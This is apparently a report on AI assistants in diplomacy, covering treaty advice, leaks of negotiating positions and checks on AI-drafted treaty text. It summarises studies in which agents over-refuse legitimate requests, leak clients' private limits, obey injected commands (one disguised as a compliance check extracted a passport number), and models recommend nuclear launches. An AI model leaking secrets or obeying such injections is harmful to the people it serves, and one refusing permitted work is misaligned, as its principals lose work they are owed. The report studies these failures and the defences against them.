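Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly each word is chosen. The results come from a single model, with ten simulations per change, and the scores still rose over the course of the game. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave way on everything would have scored very well.

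The experiment shows that adding fewer than 50 words can make a model more cautious. Instructions favouring attack similarly changed how a model played Diplomacy. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but this may only hide how close the model was to recommending something else.

The language of the analysis can also affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs.

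Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although it added no information about the crisis.

Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so switching to Japanese is not a general safeguard. Touchent also designed the scenario so that launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention casualties. Even so, two delegations that use the same model in different languages could receive different advice, so a ministry should test its assistant in each language its staff use.

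### How far the results apply to real talks

These studies differ greatly from a treaty negotiation, and few evaluations resemble a delegation's work. In Payne's study, the states are fictional and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Jensen and colleagues partly address this by using real states and scenarios based on research into past crises. Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those valid. The voting test of Choi and colleagues goes further, since it uses real drafts and real votes.

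Forced choices are a more serious problem for the arms-control results than for those on other topics, as the 14 conditional answers show. Across all topics, 40 of the 136 answers in the check rejected the listed options, but for 28 of those 40, at least one of two reviewers thought the model's alternative was closest to the option it had usually chosen before.

Without a human baseline, nobody knows whether declining 70% of the time is too often. Governments have turned down many arms-control treaties, sometimes for good reasons. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a large group. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with a group of MBA participants by giving them the same briefings and options in four simulations. A treaty benchmark could use the same method, but it would need experienced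 negotiators rather than business students.

A model that recommends both joining and staying out when given the same facts has a problem whatever experts would say, so a human baseline would not settle the question of consistency. Human advisers also change their minds, but they usually remember what they said the day before, and a colleague can ask them why they changed.

Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies, and the exact percentages may not hold for the newer ones. But ministries do not always run the newest model. StateChat, for example, uses GPT-4.1, which is older than the GPT-5.2 that Payne and Jensen tested. A ministry can use these studies to decide what to test, but it has to run the tests on its own system, with its own instructions and documents.

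### Asking more than once

A single answer does not show how firmly a model recommends something. Suppose a model would recommend joining a treaty in a share $p$ of runs. The chance that five independent answers all agree is

$$P = p^5 + (1-p)^5$$

If $p$ is 0.8, one answer in five will recommend staying out, and five answers will all agree only 33% of the time. If the model is evenly split, they will all agree 6% of the time. Five identical answers therefore make an even split unlikely, but the model could still recommend the opposite in a substantial minority of its answers.

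A delegation that asks a model the same question repeatedly should also vary details that ought not to affect the answer, such as the order of the options. Suppose it asks 20 times whether to join a test-ban treaty, and half of the prompts list "join" first. The model recommends joining in four of those ten, and in nine of the ten that list "join" second. The recommendation depends largely on the order, so the delegation should give little weight to the total of 13 in 20, even though it looks like moderate support for joining.

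Consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. Officials therefore have to judge a model's reasons as well as the consistency of its answers, and a conditional answer gives them more to judge than a yes or no. If the model recommends joining a test ban only with on-site inspections, they can check whether their mandate allows them to demand inspections and whether the other states might accept them.

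## How a negotiator's confidential position can leak

An assistant needs a delegation's mandate to check offers against it, but every system that holds the delegation's limits is another place they can leak from. Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and officials for access to people who need aid, ran into this problem early. In 2024, more than a hundred of them, from organisations such as the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and the United Nations, experimented with ChatGPT in a summer training programme.

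### What aid negotiators did with ChatGPT

*Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 used two real, anonymised cases to fill in planning templates that negotiators normally complete by hand. One template sorts a dispute into agreed facts, contested facts, shared norms and conflicting norms. Another sets out each side's stated position, then the reasoning and motives behind it. GPT-4 completed such a template in seconds, compared with the hours or days practitioners need.

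Across 30 runs on one of the cases, the model's versions of these two templates had average similarity scores of 0.93 and 0.92 out of 1 when compared with practitioners' versions. The score compares general meaning, so a version that listed a disputed fact as agreed could still score high. The result is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, interviewed 14 negotiators and then watched 18 others plan negotiations. Each of the 18 had 20 minutes to use ChatGPT to plan a case from an anonymised file, and another 20 minutes to plan a second case with a tool the researchers had built. Participants said both tools saved a lot of time, and one had used ChatGPT to condense years of meeting minutes. But in a hostage case, ChatGPT gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers. It also did not point out when a file lacked important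 information.

Ten of the 18 study participants pasted the whole case file into ChatGPT. This did no harm in the study, but doing the same with a real file would expose it. Interviewees worried about people in conflict zones who had given them information, and one called their organisation's guidance on AI vague. Another feared breaches at first but later became comfortable pasting in transcripts of discussions, which can reveal a position just as well as the confidential documents they still withheld.

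The researchers' own tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, places possible compromises on a scale that marks each side's red line and bottom line. One participant wanted to use the tool to clarify the mandate with the organisation that had issued it. Confidentiality is hard to combine with usefulness here because, to be accurate, the tool needs the information that a counterpart would most like to have.

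### What a leak costs

Suppose the two states in the fisheries example are bargaining over an annual licence fee. The coastal state needs at least €40 million, and the fishing state will pay at most €70 million, its reservation point. If neither knows the other's limit, they settle at €55 million. If the coastal state learns the fishing state's limit, it holds out for €68 million.

| | Fee | Coastal state's gain | Fishing state's gain |
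|---|---|---|---|
| Limits stay secret | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Coastal state knows the buyer's limit | 68 | 28 | 2 |

The fishing state still signs, because a gain of 2 million a year is better than no agreement, but its gain has fallen from 15 million a year, a loss of 130 million over a ten-year treaty. It may never discover the leak, since a coastal state that knows the limit looks much like one that bargains hard.

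These figures also help a delegation decide whether a tool is worth the risk. If the tool adds a 10% chance of such a leak, the expected cost is 10% of 13 million, or 1.3 million a year, which is more than the delegation would gain by saving a few officials some hours of reading.

### Public chatbots and the provider's records

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The uploads triggered internal security alerts and a Department of Homeland Security review, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* quotes the agency's reply that it blocks ChatGPT by default and had granted him a temporary exception. The agency therefore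 restricted ChatGPT and detected the uploads, but detecting an upload does not make it possible to retrieve the file.

Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the agency in a letter whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. Once a file is on a provider's servers, the sender depends on the provider to delete it.

China's Ministry of State Security has also disclosed that staff at a research institute leaked secrets by using AI software against the rules, as reported in Sina's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026). Neither the American nor the Chinese case involved a treaty, but one of the Geneva diplomats Foloppe interviewed had also given ChatGPT sensitive information.

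After a negotiator uploads a confidential position, someone would still have to get it from the provider for it to reach the counterpart, for instance by hacking the provider or through the courts. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order covered even conversations that users had deleted, but not OpenAI's enterprise service.

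The case meant that a diplomat who deleted a conversation about a mandate could not count on the provider to erase it, even though the case did not concern diplomacy. The risk is greater when a government negotiates with the provider's home state, because that state's authorities may be able to demand the records by law.

### Hidden instructions in incoming documents

A counterpart can also try to extract a position through prompt injection. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often negotiating agents obey injected commands. Seventeen models acted for a simulated client in consumer disputes, such as refund claims, and in private sales. In some episodes, the other side's message contained an instruction to hand over personal details or accept an offer, and the models complied in 5% to 57% of these episodes. One message, disguised as an automated compliance check, requested the client's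 passport number and home address, and Google's Gemma-4-12B supplied both.

Liu tested only models with downloadable weights, most of them small, and limited or turned off their reasoning. The strongest commercial models may resist better. Liu also put the commands in messages rather than in retrieved files, although a model receives both as text.

Retrieval can make the problem worse. If a diplomat asks how an annex compares with the mandate, the software adds passages from both documents to the model's input. A command hidden in the annex could then cause the model to reveal confidential text from the mandate. That text would still have to reach the other side, for example in a draft reply that mentions a figure from the mandate and that a busy official sends unread.

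### Agents that state or show their limit

An agent can reveal its client's limit even when no one is attacking it. In Liu's test, the 17 models told the other side the client's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. All but one did this more often than they accepted a deal worse than the limit. Even the model with the best overall results made this mistake. It wrote that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint without an agreement "at or above $145", and the client got $145.

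Liu measured the loss from a leak using a simple rule-based agent that captured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the agent's limit, the agent's gain fell to zero, because Liu had programmed the counterpart to offer exactly that limit once it was disclosed. In the fisheries example, the fishing state would pay the full 70. Liu notes that this is a worst case, since AI counterparts often fail to exploit a limit disclosed to them.

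Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models against a counterpart that probes for information and applies pressure. In their worked example, a used-car owner asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 and tells the agent to keep the lower figure private. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals that the seller would accept $12,000.

Nine of the models leaked private facts in 12% of conversations and refused legitimate requests in 14%. Three others leaked in only 3% but refused legitimate requests in 67%. An agent that refused to summarise the mandate for the delegation's own chief negotiator would be of little use, even if it kept the mandate secret. Li and Shi tried better instructions and further training, but neither produced a model that did well on both measures.

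A pattern of offers can also reveal a limit that the agent never mentions. In Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, a simulated buyer makes the offer

$$o_t = o_1 + (\theta - o_1)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha}$$

in round $t$ of $T$. Here $o_1$ is the starting point, $\theta$ is the secret limit and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the buyer concedes. If the fishing state starts from 46, has a limit of 70 and moves in three equal steps ($\alpha = 1$), it offers 54, 62 and 70. A coastal state that knows the method can work out the 70 as soon as it sees the 62.

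Rani trained three kinds of prediction software on such sequences. The software estimated the buyer's limit to within 5% of the range of possible values in about 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would be that close in about 10%. These results overstate the danger for careful negotiators, because Rani's buyer always follows the same formula and offers its full limit if the talks reach the last round. An agent that concedes by a fixed rule would be similarly exposed.

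### A supplier that many clients share

A mistake at an outside company can expose several governments at once. The closest case, which did not involve AI, occurred in South Korea. On 2 June 2026, about a week before President Lee Jae Myung left for Europe, someone uploaded a file containing personal details of Lee and 167 members of his party to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. The Korea Times' *Gov't probing 'all possibilities' in leak of personal data of President Lee* (2026) reports that the file stayed accessible for about five months. Officials blamed the handling of the document rather than hacking, and were investigating whether an outside contractor was involved.

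According to Xinhua, someone may have uploaded the file just to check that it was safe. The Korea Times' *Personal data in foreign ministry email attachments leaked* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry later found that personal data from some of its email attachments had been exposed through the same site since January.

A company that runs assistants for several foreign ministries would hold revealing files from each of them, and it might serve both sides of the same negotiation. Each delegation would then depend on the company to keep the two sets of files apart, and would have little way to check that it did.

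### A counterpart with the same model

A counterpart that runs its own copy of a delegation's model may be able to predict the model's advice without seeing any of the delegation's files.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested how predictable models are in a simple game. One player chooses top or bottom while the other chooses left or right. In one version, the prizes are:

| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
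|---|---|---|
| First player chooses top | First $80, second $10 | First $10, second $20 |
| First player chooses bottom | First $10, second $20 | First $20, second $10 |

A first player who always chooses top, tempted by the $80 prize, is easy to beat. The game-theoretic solution is to choose top at random half the time, which limits the second player to an average of $15. When the six models in the study could reason before answering, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of cases with this pattern of prizes. Against a model that chooses top 95% of the time, a second player who always chooses right earns an average of 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = $19.50, which is 30% more than $15.

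Foster then gave the models a random-number tool. With it, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna no longer gave an informed opponent a measurable advantage. The other four still let an opponent earn about 4% to 14% more than it should, averaged over all versions of the game. Some of them often chose not to use the tool. Foster suggests that experience against one copy of a model could help an opponent beat other copies with similar instructions.

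Treaty talks are far more complicated than this game, and the counterpart would not have the delegation's instructions or documents. But it could give its copy a range of guessed limits and see which one leads to the offers it has received. It could also use the copy to generate thousands of practice negotiations as the training data that an attack like Rani's requires. Foster did not test this kind of attack.

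### Matching safeguards to the routes

No single safeguard covers all of these routes, and some that close one make another easier.

| Route | Safeguards that help most |
|---|---|
| Public chatbot | A model on the ministry's own systems |
| Provider's logs and court orders | A model on the ministry's own systems |
| Hidden instructions | Screening incoming documents; separate models for reading and advising |
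| Agent that states or shows its limit | Keeping the limit out of the model; less regular concessions |
| Shared supplier | A model on the ministry's own systems; access by compartment |
| Counterpart with the same model | Secrecy about the model; officials who choose the offers |

In their study of planning templates, Ma and colleagues recommend open models that an organisation can run itself, because no outside company receives the questions. The ministry has to pay for hardware and specialists, and may have to accept a weaker model than the best commercial ones. Running a model in-house may also be impractical in conflict zones, where, according to Ma and colleagues, power is unstable and export sanctions restrict the graphics cards such models need.

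A ministry that runs a model in-house also becomes responsible for keeping intruders out. Park (2026), in *Personal data of 10,000 diplomats leaked in suspected cyberattack*, describes a break-in at an online training system run by South Korea's foreign ministry. It began in April 2025 and exposed the data of up to 10,000 diplomats and officials for nearly ten months. If anyone can download the in-house model, the counterpart can too, so the ministry should keep its choice of model secret.

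The ministry can divide its files so that the assistant retrieves only what the person asking may read. An official drafting the article on inspections, for example, would get earlier inspection clauses but not the confidential limit on the licence fee. The retrieval software has to enforce this restriction before any text reaches the model, because a model that has received confidential information may reveal it even when instructed not to.

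If files are divided into compartments, someone has to label them and keep the labels current as people change jobs. The assistant's answers also get worse, because it cannot warn the drafting official that a clause exceeds the mandate if it cannot see the mandate. Compartments do not protect against mistakes by the few people with full access, and someone who can read many permitted files may still work out the negotiating limit from them.

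A delegation can use the model to draft arguments and compare packages without giving it the delegation's reservation point, the worst terms it would accept. An official then checks each proposed offer against that limit. Neither an error nor an attack can make the model disclose a limit it was never given. This needs no special hardware, so small missions and aid organisations can afford it. However, the delegation cannot use the model to check how close a package comes to the limit.

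Replacing the official with a program that answers yes or no to each proposed offer would be quicker but could reveal the limit. If there are 64 possible limits, an agent that can question the program freely needs only six answers to find the right one, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining limits. The program should check only offers that an official is about to send, and report the result to the official rather than the agent.

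A check on offers also cannot replace withholding the negotiator's limit from the agent. Liu added a similar check to one agent that knew its limit. The check stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosure, because it did not examine the agent's messages. A filter on outgoing text could catch the number itself but would probably miss a hint such as "she's pretty motivated", which Li and Shi also count as a failure.

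The pattern of offers can still reveal the limit even if only the official knows it. Rani proposes adding random variation to the offers, especially the early ones. This reduced the prediction software's accuracy to between 33% and 40%. It also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 97.0% to 90.4%, and the talks took about 1.4 times as long. The average final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the buyer's limit. Rani counts this as an improvement, but a buyer with a limit of 70 would pay about 63.6 instead of 62.3.

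Before the assistant reads a foreign draft, software can screen it by converting it to plain text, removing comments and invisible characters, and flagging sentences that look like commands to a machine. Screening causes delays and false alarms, especially because treaties are full of instructions such as "the parties shall submit". Converting to plain text also removes tracked changes, which a delegation may need. A command phrased like an ordinary clause can still get through. The screening should run on the ministry's own systems, since sending confidential drafts to an outside scanner would repeat the mistake that investigators suspect in South Korea.

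A ministry can protect its confidential mandate by using one model to read the counterpart's documents and another to advise the delegation. Only the advising model is given the mandate, so a command hidden in the documents cannot make the reading model reveal it. The advising model should have no means of sending messages outside the delegation. This arrangement requires the ministry to run two systems, and an official has to spend time checking the reading model's work when drafts arrive overnight. The separation does less to protect the quality of the advice, because any mistake the official misses still reaches the advising model.

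When the other side has the same model, officials can ask theirs for several possible offers and choose among them for reasons they have not given it. If they want to be unpredictable, Foster's results suggest that they should set the probabilities themselves and make the random draw without the model, because the models tested seldom randomised reliably on their own. Choosing at random does little harm when the options are about equally good, but if one is clearly better, officials would sometimes make a worse offer just to stay unpredictable.

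## What it takes to check agreement text drafted with AI

Once delegations have settled their terms, a language model can write the treaty text in seconds. A mistake in that text can bind a state for as long as the treaty lasts. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how to interpret a treaty, how to correct it, and when an error lets a state get out of it. It has no special rule for software, so a model's mistake falls under the same articles as an official's.

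### Why the wording matters so much

Once the negotiating states have authenticated a text under Article 10 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must start from the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose (Article 31). The context includes the preamble and annexes. A word has a special meaning only if someone can establish that the parties intended it.

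Drafts and minutes of the talks matter less than the final text. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows interpreters to use them to confirm a reading, or to find one when the text is ambiguous, obscure or leads to an absurd result. A model's error often causes none of these problems. If it writes "within 30 days" instead of "within 90 days", the text is still clear, and nothing in it prompts a reader to check the drafts. Even when the text is unclear, a delegation's log of its conversations with its AI assistant would probably help little, because the other side never saw it.

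Under Article 33, authentic texts of a treaty in different languages have equal authority unless the parties choose one to prevail, and they are presumed to have the same meaning. If a difference remains after the usual methods of interpretation, the reader has to adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts. A wrong word in the French text can therefore change what the treaty requires, even if the English text is correct.

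### Whether a model's mistake would release a state

In most cases, a drafting error would not invalidate a state's consent to a treaty. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke an error to do so only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. An error that affects only the wording leaves the treaty valid, and the parties correct it under Article 79.

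Suppose both sides in the fisheries talks agreed on 50,000 tonnes, and a model merging two drafts wrote 5,000. If both states accept that this is an error, they can initial a correction, exchange notes or sign a new text. The corrected version normally counts as the treaty's wording from the start. If the treaty has a custodian, the custodian proposes the correction and sets a deadline for objections. If a state objects, the custodian can only pass the objection on. A state that gains from the error can deny that there was one, and the other state must then argue against a number that looks clear.

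Suppose the coastal state agreed to 50,000 tonnes because its assistant reported a fish stock of 400,000 tonnes, when the survey gave 40,000. That is an error of fact, and probably an essential one. But a state cannot invoke Article 48 if it contributed to the error by its own conduct or had warning of a possible error. Relying on an unchecked summary looks like a contribution, and the state may also have had warning, since models are well known to invent figures. It would have a better case if the figure came from the other side's paper, though it might still have to explain why nobody checked the survey.

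If the other side knowingly inserted the false figure, Article 49 on fraud applies. The deceived state may challenge the whole treaty or, if the affected clauses are separable, only those clauses. A hidden command that made a delegation's assistant misreport an annex might well count as fraud, but the deceived state would have to show who put it there.

A model can also draft a term that goes beyond the mandate. If a representative with authority to bind the state signs it, the state is bound by the term under Article 47 unless it had already told the other negotiating states about the restriction in the mandate. Governments rarely do this because it would reveal their instructions. If the treaty requires ratification, the government can still refuse to ratify it. Under Article 45, a state that notices any of these problems but continues to treat the treaty as valid may lose the right to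 object.

### Errors that people made without AI

Human reviewers can miss many errors, as they did in South Korea's free trade agreement with the European Union, signed in October 2010. Seoul withdrew the text from parliament twice because of mistranslations, and in April 2011 the trade ministry announced 207 errors in the Korean version (187 translation errors and 20 typos), as Kim Tae-gyu reported in *Heads may roll for FTA mistranslations*. In a Reuters article of 4 April 2011, Jack Kim reported 32 newly discovered errors, so the 207 may include some from earlier rounds.

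The trade minister said the ministry had lacked time and had not obtained reviews from outside experts. Jack Kim's report also mentions overworked employees. Later that month the cabinet withdrew the bill for a separate agreement with the United States, again because of translation errors, according to China Daily's *Korea-US FTA bill withdrawn for translation errors* (2011).

Both sides remained bound by the EU agreement despite the mistakes. South Korea consulted the EU about corrections and prepared a new text for parliament, much as Article 79 provides when language versions do not match. The case is a limited baseline for AI because the 207 errors are only those the audit found, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many sentences the translators handled.

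One faulty article in the Treaty of Wuchale had serious consequences. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia and the Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli signed the treaty on 2 May 1889, in Amharic and Italian. In the Amharic text of Article 17, the emperor could use the Italian government in his dealings with other powers. In the Italian text, he "consents" to use it, which Italy read as an obligation. Another article stated that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal force.

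In October 1889 Italy told the other European powers that Ethiopia had become its protectorate. Menelik rejected the claim. Rubenson's *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* recounts that diplomacy failed and the battle of Adwa followed. Ethiopia defeated the Italian army there in 1896, and the peace treaty later that year annulled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's independence.

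Historians disagree about how the difference arose. Giglio (1964), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, argues that Menelik refused an obligation and that the two negotiators agreed on an option instead. In Giglio's account, the Amharic text recorded this, but Antonelli left the Italian wording as it stood in the draft he had brought from Rome because he gave more weight to what the two men had said than to the written text. Cochrane, discussing Rubenson's research, calls the question unresolved but thinks the evidence suggests the difference was deliberate.

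Under today's rules, Menelik might have been able to invalidate his consent under Article 49 if he had been deliberately deceived. If the wording was an honest mistake, he would have had to ask Italy to agree to a correction, which Italy had every reason to refuse. If Giglio is right, a language model could make the same kind of mistake, since a model working from an outdated draft will reproduce the old wording as fluently as the new.

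Having learned from experience, Ethiopia's Menelik proposed that an agreed French translation decide any dispute between the English and Amharic texts of the 1897 treaty with Britain, and Britain agreed.

### Eight checks, in order

A delegation that drafts with a model can check the text in eight steps. The steps begin with the record of changes because the later ones depend on knowing which text is current.

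| Step | What software can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the origin of every clause | Which person or model produced the wording, from which draft and when | Whether the official who approved it understood its effect |
| 2. Compare each change with the mandate | Which words have changed | Whether the change stays within instructions |
| 3. Test defined terms and cross-references | Whether each term has a single definition and each reference leads to a real article | Whether it leads to the right article |
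| 4. List who must do what by when | Duties with no date or no named party | Whether a duty is firm, conditional or deliberately loose |
| 5. Recompute the annexes | Totals, conversions and dates | Which of two conflicting figures the parties agreed |
| 6. Compare the language versions | Numbers, dates, references and missing paragraphs | Whether the words have the same legal effect |
| 7. Search for conflicts with existing treaties | A list of treaties with the same parties or subject | Whether the obligations really clash |
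| 8. Have a lawyer read it as the opponent would | Nothing | Which hostile readings could succeed |

The record of origin is most useful where a model wrote the clause. It should include the official's instruction and any earlier treaty the wording came from. If a model had reworked a draft to favour one side, as in the one Dmitriev described, the record would show which clauses had changed. A note that the parties left a phrase vague on purpose also keeps a later editor, human or machine, from making it more precise.

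Ordinary comparison software should produce the list of changes. It compares every character and gives the same result each time, whereas a language model asked what has changed may summarise and leave something out. An official who knows the mandate then checks the list, so nobody has to give the software the delegation's negotiating limits.

Software is well suited to checking annexes. Suppose the fisheries treaty allows a total catch of 50,000 tonnes, but its annex allots 22,000 tonnes to herring, 18,000 to mackerel and 12,000 to cod, which adds up to 52,000. A spreadsheet can find the discrepancy, but only the negotiators know whether the total or one of the three quotas is wrong.

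A model can help list the duties and search for conflicting treaties, since both tasks require reading ordinary sentences, but a person needs to check its output in each case. An empty search result is weak evidence that no conflict exists, because the search may have missed the relevant treaty. Under Article 30, if the two states already have a fisheries treaty, its terms continue to apply only where they are compatible with the new one. A promise to another state is harder to deal with, because the new treaty does not cancel it. If the coastal state has already given its neighbour first claim on any catch above 30,000 tonnes, it may owe the same fish to two governments.

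The lawyer in the last step should be someone who did not work on the draft, and should receive the text without the delegation's explanations. The lawyer's task is to find a reading that lets the other side keep the agreement's benefits and avoid its duties. A model can quickly suggest such readings, but a person has to judge which of them a tribunal might accept.

Corrections can introduce new errors. Deleting one article, for example, changes the number of every article after it. The delegation therefore has to repeat the affected checks after every change and finally compare the signing copy with the text it approved.

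### When "shall" becomes "should"

In an invented fisheries agreement, Article 7 reads, "The fishing state shall report each vessel's catch to the coastal state within 48 hours of landing." Article 12 allows the coastal state to suspend a vessel's licence if the fishing state breaches an obligation under Article 7. Late in the talks, an official asks a language model to make the chapter's tone more consistent. Several neighbouring paragraphs contain recommendations, and the model changes "shall report" to "should report".

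The sentence is still grammatical and still includes the deadline, but the treaty now recommends reporting instead of requiring it. The coastal state's power of suspension therefore depends on an obligation that no longer exists.

Comparison software would show the changed word, and the record of origin would show that no negotiator had asked for it. If the mandate requires compulsory reporting, the official who reviews the changes has to reject this one. The cross-reference test would find no error, because Article 12 still points to a real article. The list of duties would lose a row, which somebody may notice. The French version might say *communique*, in the present tense that French treaties use for duties. Software that looks for a French equivalent of "shall" could miss the mismatch, but a legal translator should notice it. A lawyer reading the text for the fishing state would argue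 that late reports do not breach the agreement.

If the word that replaced "shall" survives until signature, the coastal state will need the fishing state's agreement to correct it. Earlier drafts with "shall" would support both the claim that the change was a slip and the claim that the coastal state gave up the obligation as a concession. The French text and the treaty's purpose of controlling catches would help the coastal state under Article 33, but it would still have to argue for an obligation it thought it had secured.

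The choice between "shall" and "should" held up the Paris climate agreement in December 2015. The final draft of Article 4 used "shall" in a sentence on emission targets for developed countries, where earlier drafts had said "should". *Paris agreement done deal* (Rive, 2015), a law lecturer's account from the talks, explains that "shall" could have meant sending the agreement to the US Senate for approval. For an hour and a half, it looked as if the word might derail the conference. Climate Home News called it a mystery how "shall" got into the text, though a British official told the outlet that it was a typo.

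The conference presidency solved the problem by treating the change from "shall" to "should" as a "technical correction", which the secretariat read out. TWN's *Paris Update No. 17* (2015), from a network that follows the talks for developing countries, reports that some of those countries disliked this. The UN climate secretariat also issued a list of small corrections to the adopted text, *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement (English)*. It changes "Article 9, 10 and 11" to "Articles 9, 10 and 11", for example, but does not include the change to "should". A routine comparison with the previous draft would have revealed the new word before delegates gathered to adopt the text, and the parties could have discussed openly whether it was a typo.

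### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose a draft contains ten errors and each checker catches 80% of them. Let $m$ be the chance that every checker misses a given error. If the errors are equally hard to find and unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one survives is

$$P = 1 - (1-m)^{10}$$

With one checker, $m$ is 0.2 and $P$ is 89%. A second checker who works independently reduces $m$ to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and $P$ to 34%. But if the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, $m$ stays at 0.2 and $P$ at 89%.

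Real checkers fall between these extremes. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m = 0.04 + 0.16\rho$.

| Checkers, each catching 80% | Chance that all miss a given error | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 89% |
| Two that miss the same errors | 20% | 89% |
| Two with a correlation of 0.56 | 13% | 75% |
| Two independent | 4% | 34% |
| Three independent | 0.8% | 8% |

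The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies did little to help. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between providers (0.42) as between three models from Google (0.40).

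Other tests have also found that models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of AI judge. None of these studies used treaty text, so the 0.56 figure illustrates the problem but should not be used as an estimate for legal review.

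Adding a weaker checker can help more than adding a second strong one if the weaker checker misses different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. At that correlation, if one checker catches 80% of errors and the other catches 50%, about 11% of errors get past both, compared with 20% for the stronger checker alone. The delegation gets this benefit only if it follows up every flag from either checker, rather than waiting for both to agree.

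Checks are more independent when they use different methods, because a comparison program, a model and a translator are likely to miss different things. The lawyer should mark up the text before seeing the model's report. A lawyer who first reads that the model found no problems may look less carefully because of automation bias, and is then more likely to miss the same errors as the model.

Assuming that human reviewers catch 80% of errors is generous. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested human reviewers on long, mostly Chinese financial documents with planted errors. They found 61% of general errors, such as impossible dates, but only 44% of errors in reasoning, such as clauses that contradict each other. If a text has ten errors and two independent reviewers each catch half, there is a 94% chance that at least one error survives. It would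 take five such reviewers to bring this below 34%, the chance with two reviewers who each catch 80%.

### How well models draft and check legal text

The closest evidence on drafting comes from commercial contracts. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), Narayanan and Singh had four small, cheap models write almost 9,000 clauses and scored each on nine qualities. Each clause's overall rating was the worst of its nine scores, which suits legal text because good grammar does not make up for a missing exception. Only 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, while 36.3% were ambiguous or risky and 22.9% were problematic or possibly unenforceable.

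The best model, GPT-5.4 Nano, produced usable clauses 42.6% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 9.3%. The faults were typically omissions, such as a clause that capped a supplier's liability but left out the usual exceptions for fraud and breaches of confidentiality. Such an omission is easy to overlook in a treaty too, because every sentence on the page is correct.

These percentages probably make AI drafting look worse than it would be in a ministry. The prompts targeted 34 kinds of failure, and stronger models should do better. The scoring also has a weakness, since three models did most of it and people reviewed only about a tenth of the clauses. One of those three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models that did the drafting.

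Tests of language models as contract checkers show a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in about 7,500 contracts, including inconsistent terms, broken cross-references and missing provisions. On one of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the flawed documents, but its overall accuracy was only about 48% because it also flagged nearly all the clean ones. A ministry should therefore never accept a supplier's catch rate without the false-alarm rate.

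In the financial documents that He and colleagues used, GPT-4o found more of the planted errors than the human reviewers, including 79% of the general ones. But fewer than half of its flags were right, compared with over 80% of the reviewers' flags. GPT-4o had also helped to create the errors, which may have made them easier for it to spot. Across the study, models' combined scores fell from about 40% on documents of 2,500 words to 17% on documents of 50,000. Checking a long treaty article by article would avoid some of this loss, but the model could then miss a contradiction between Article 3 and Annex 9. These models are all old now, and a ministry would need to repeat the test with its own model.

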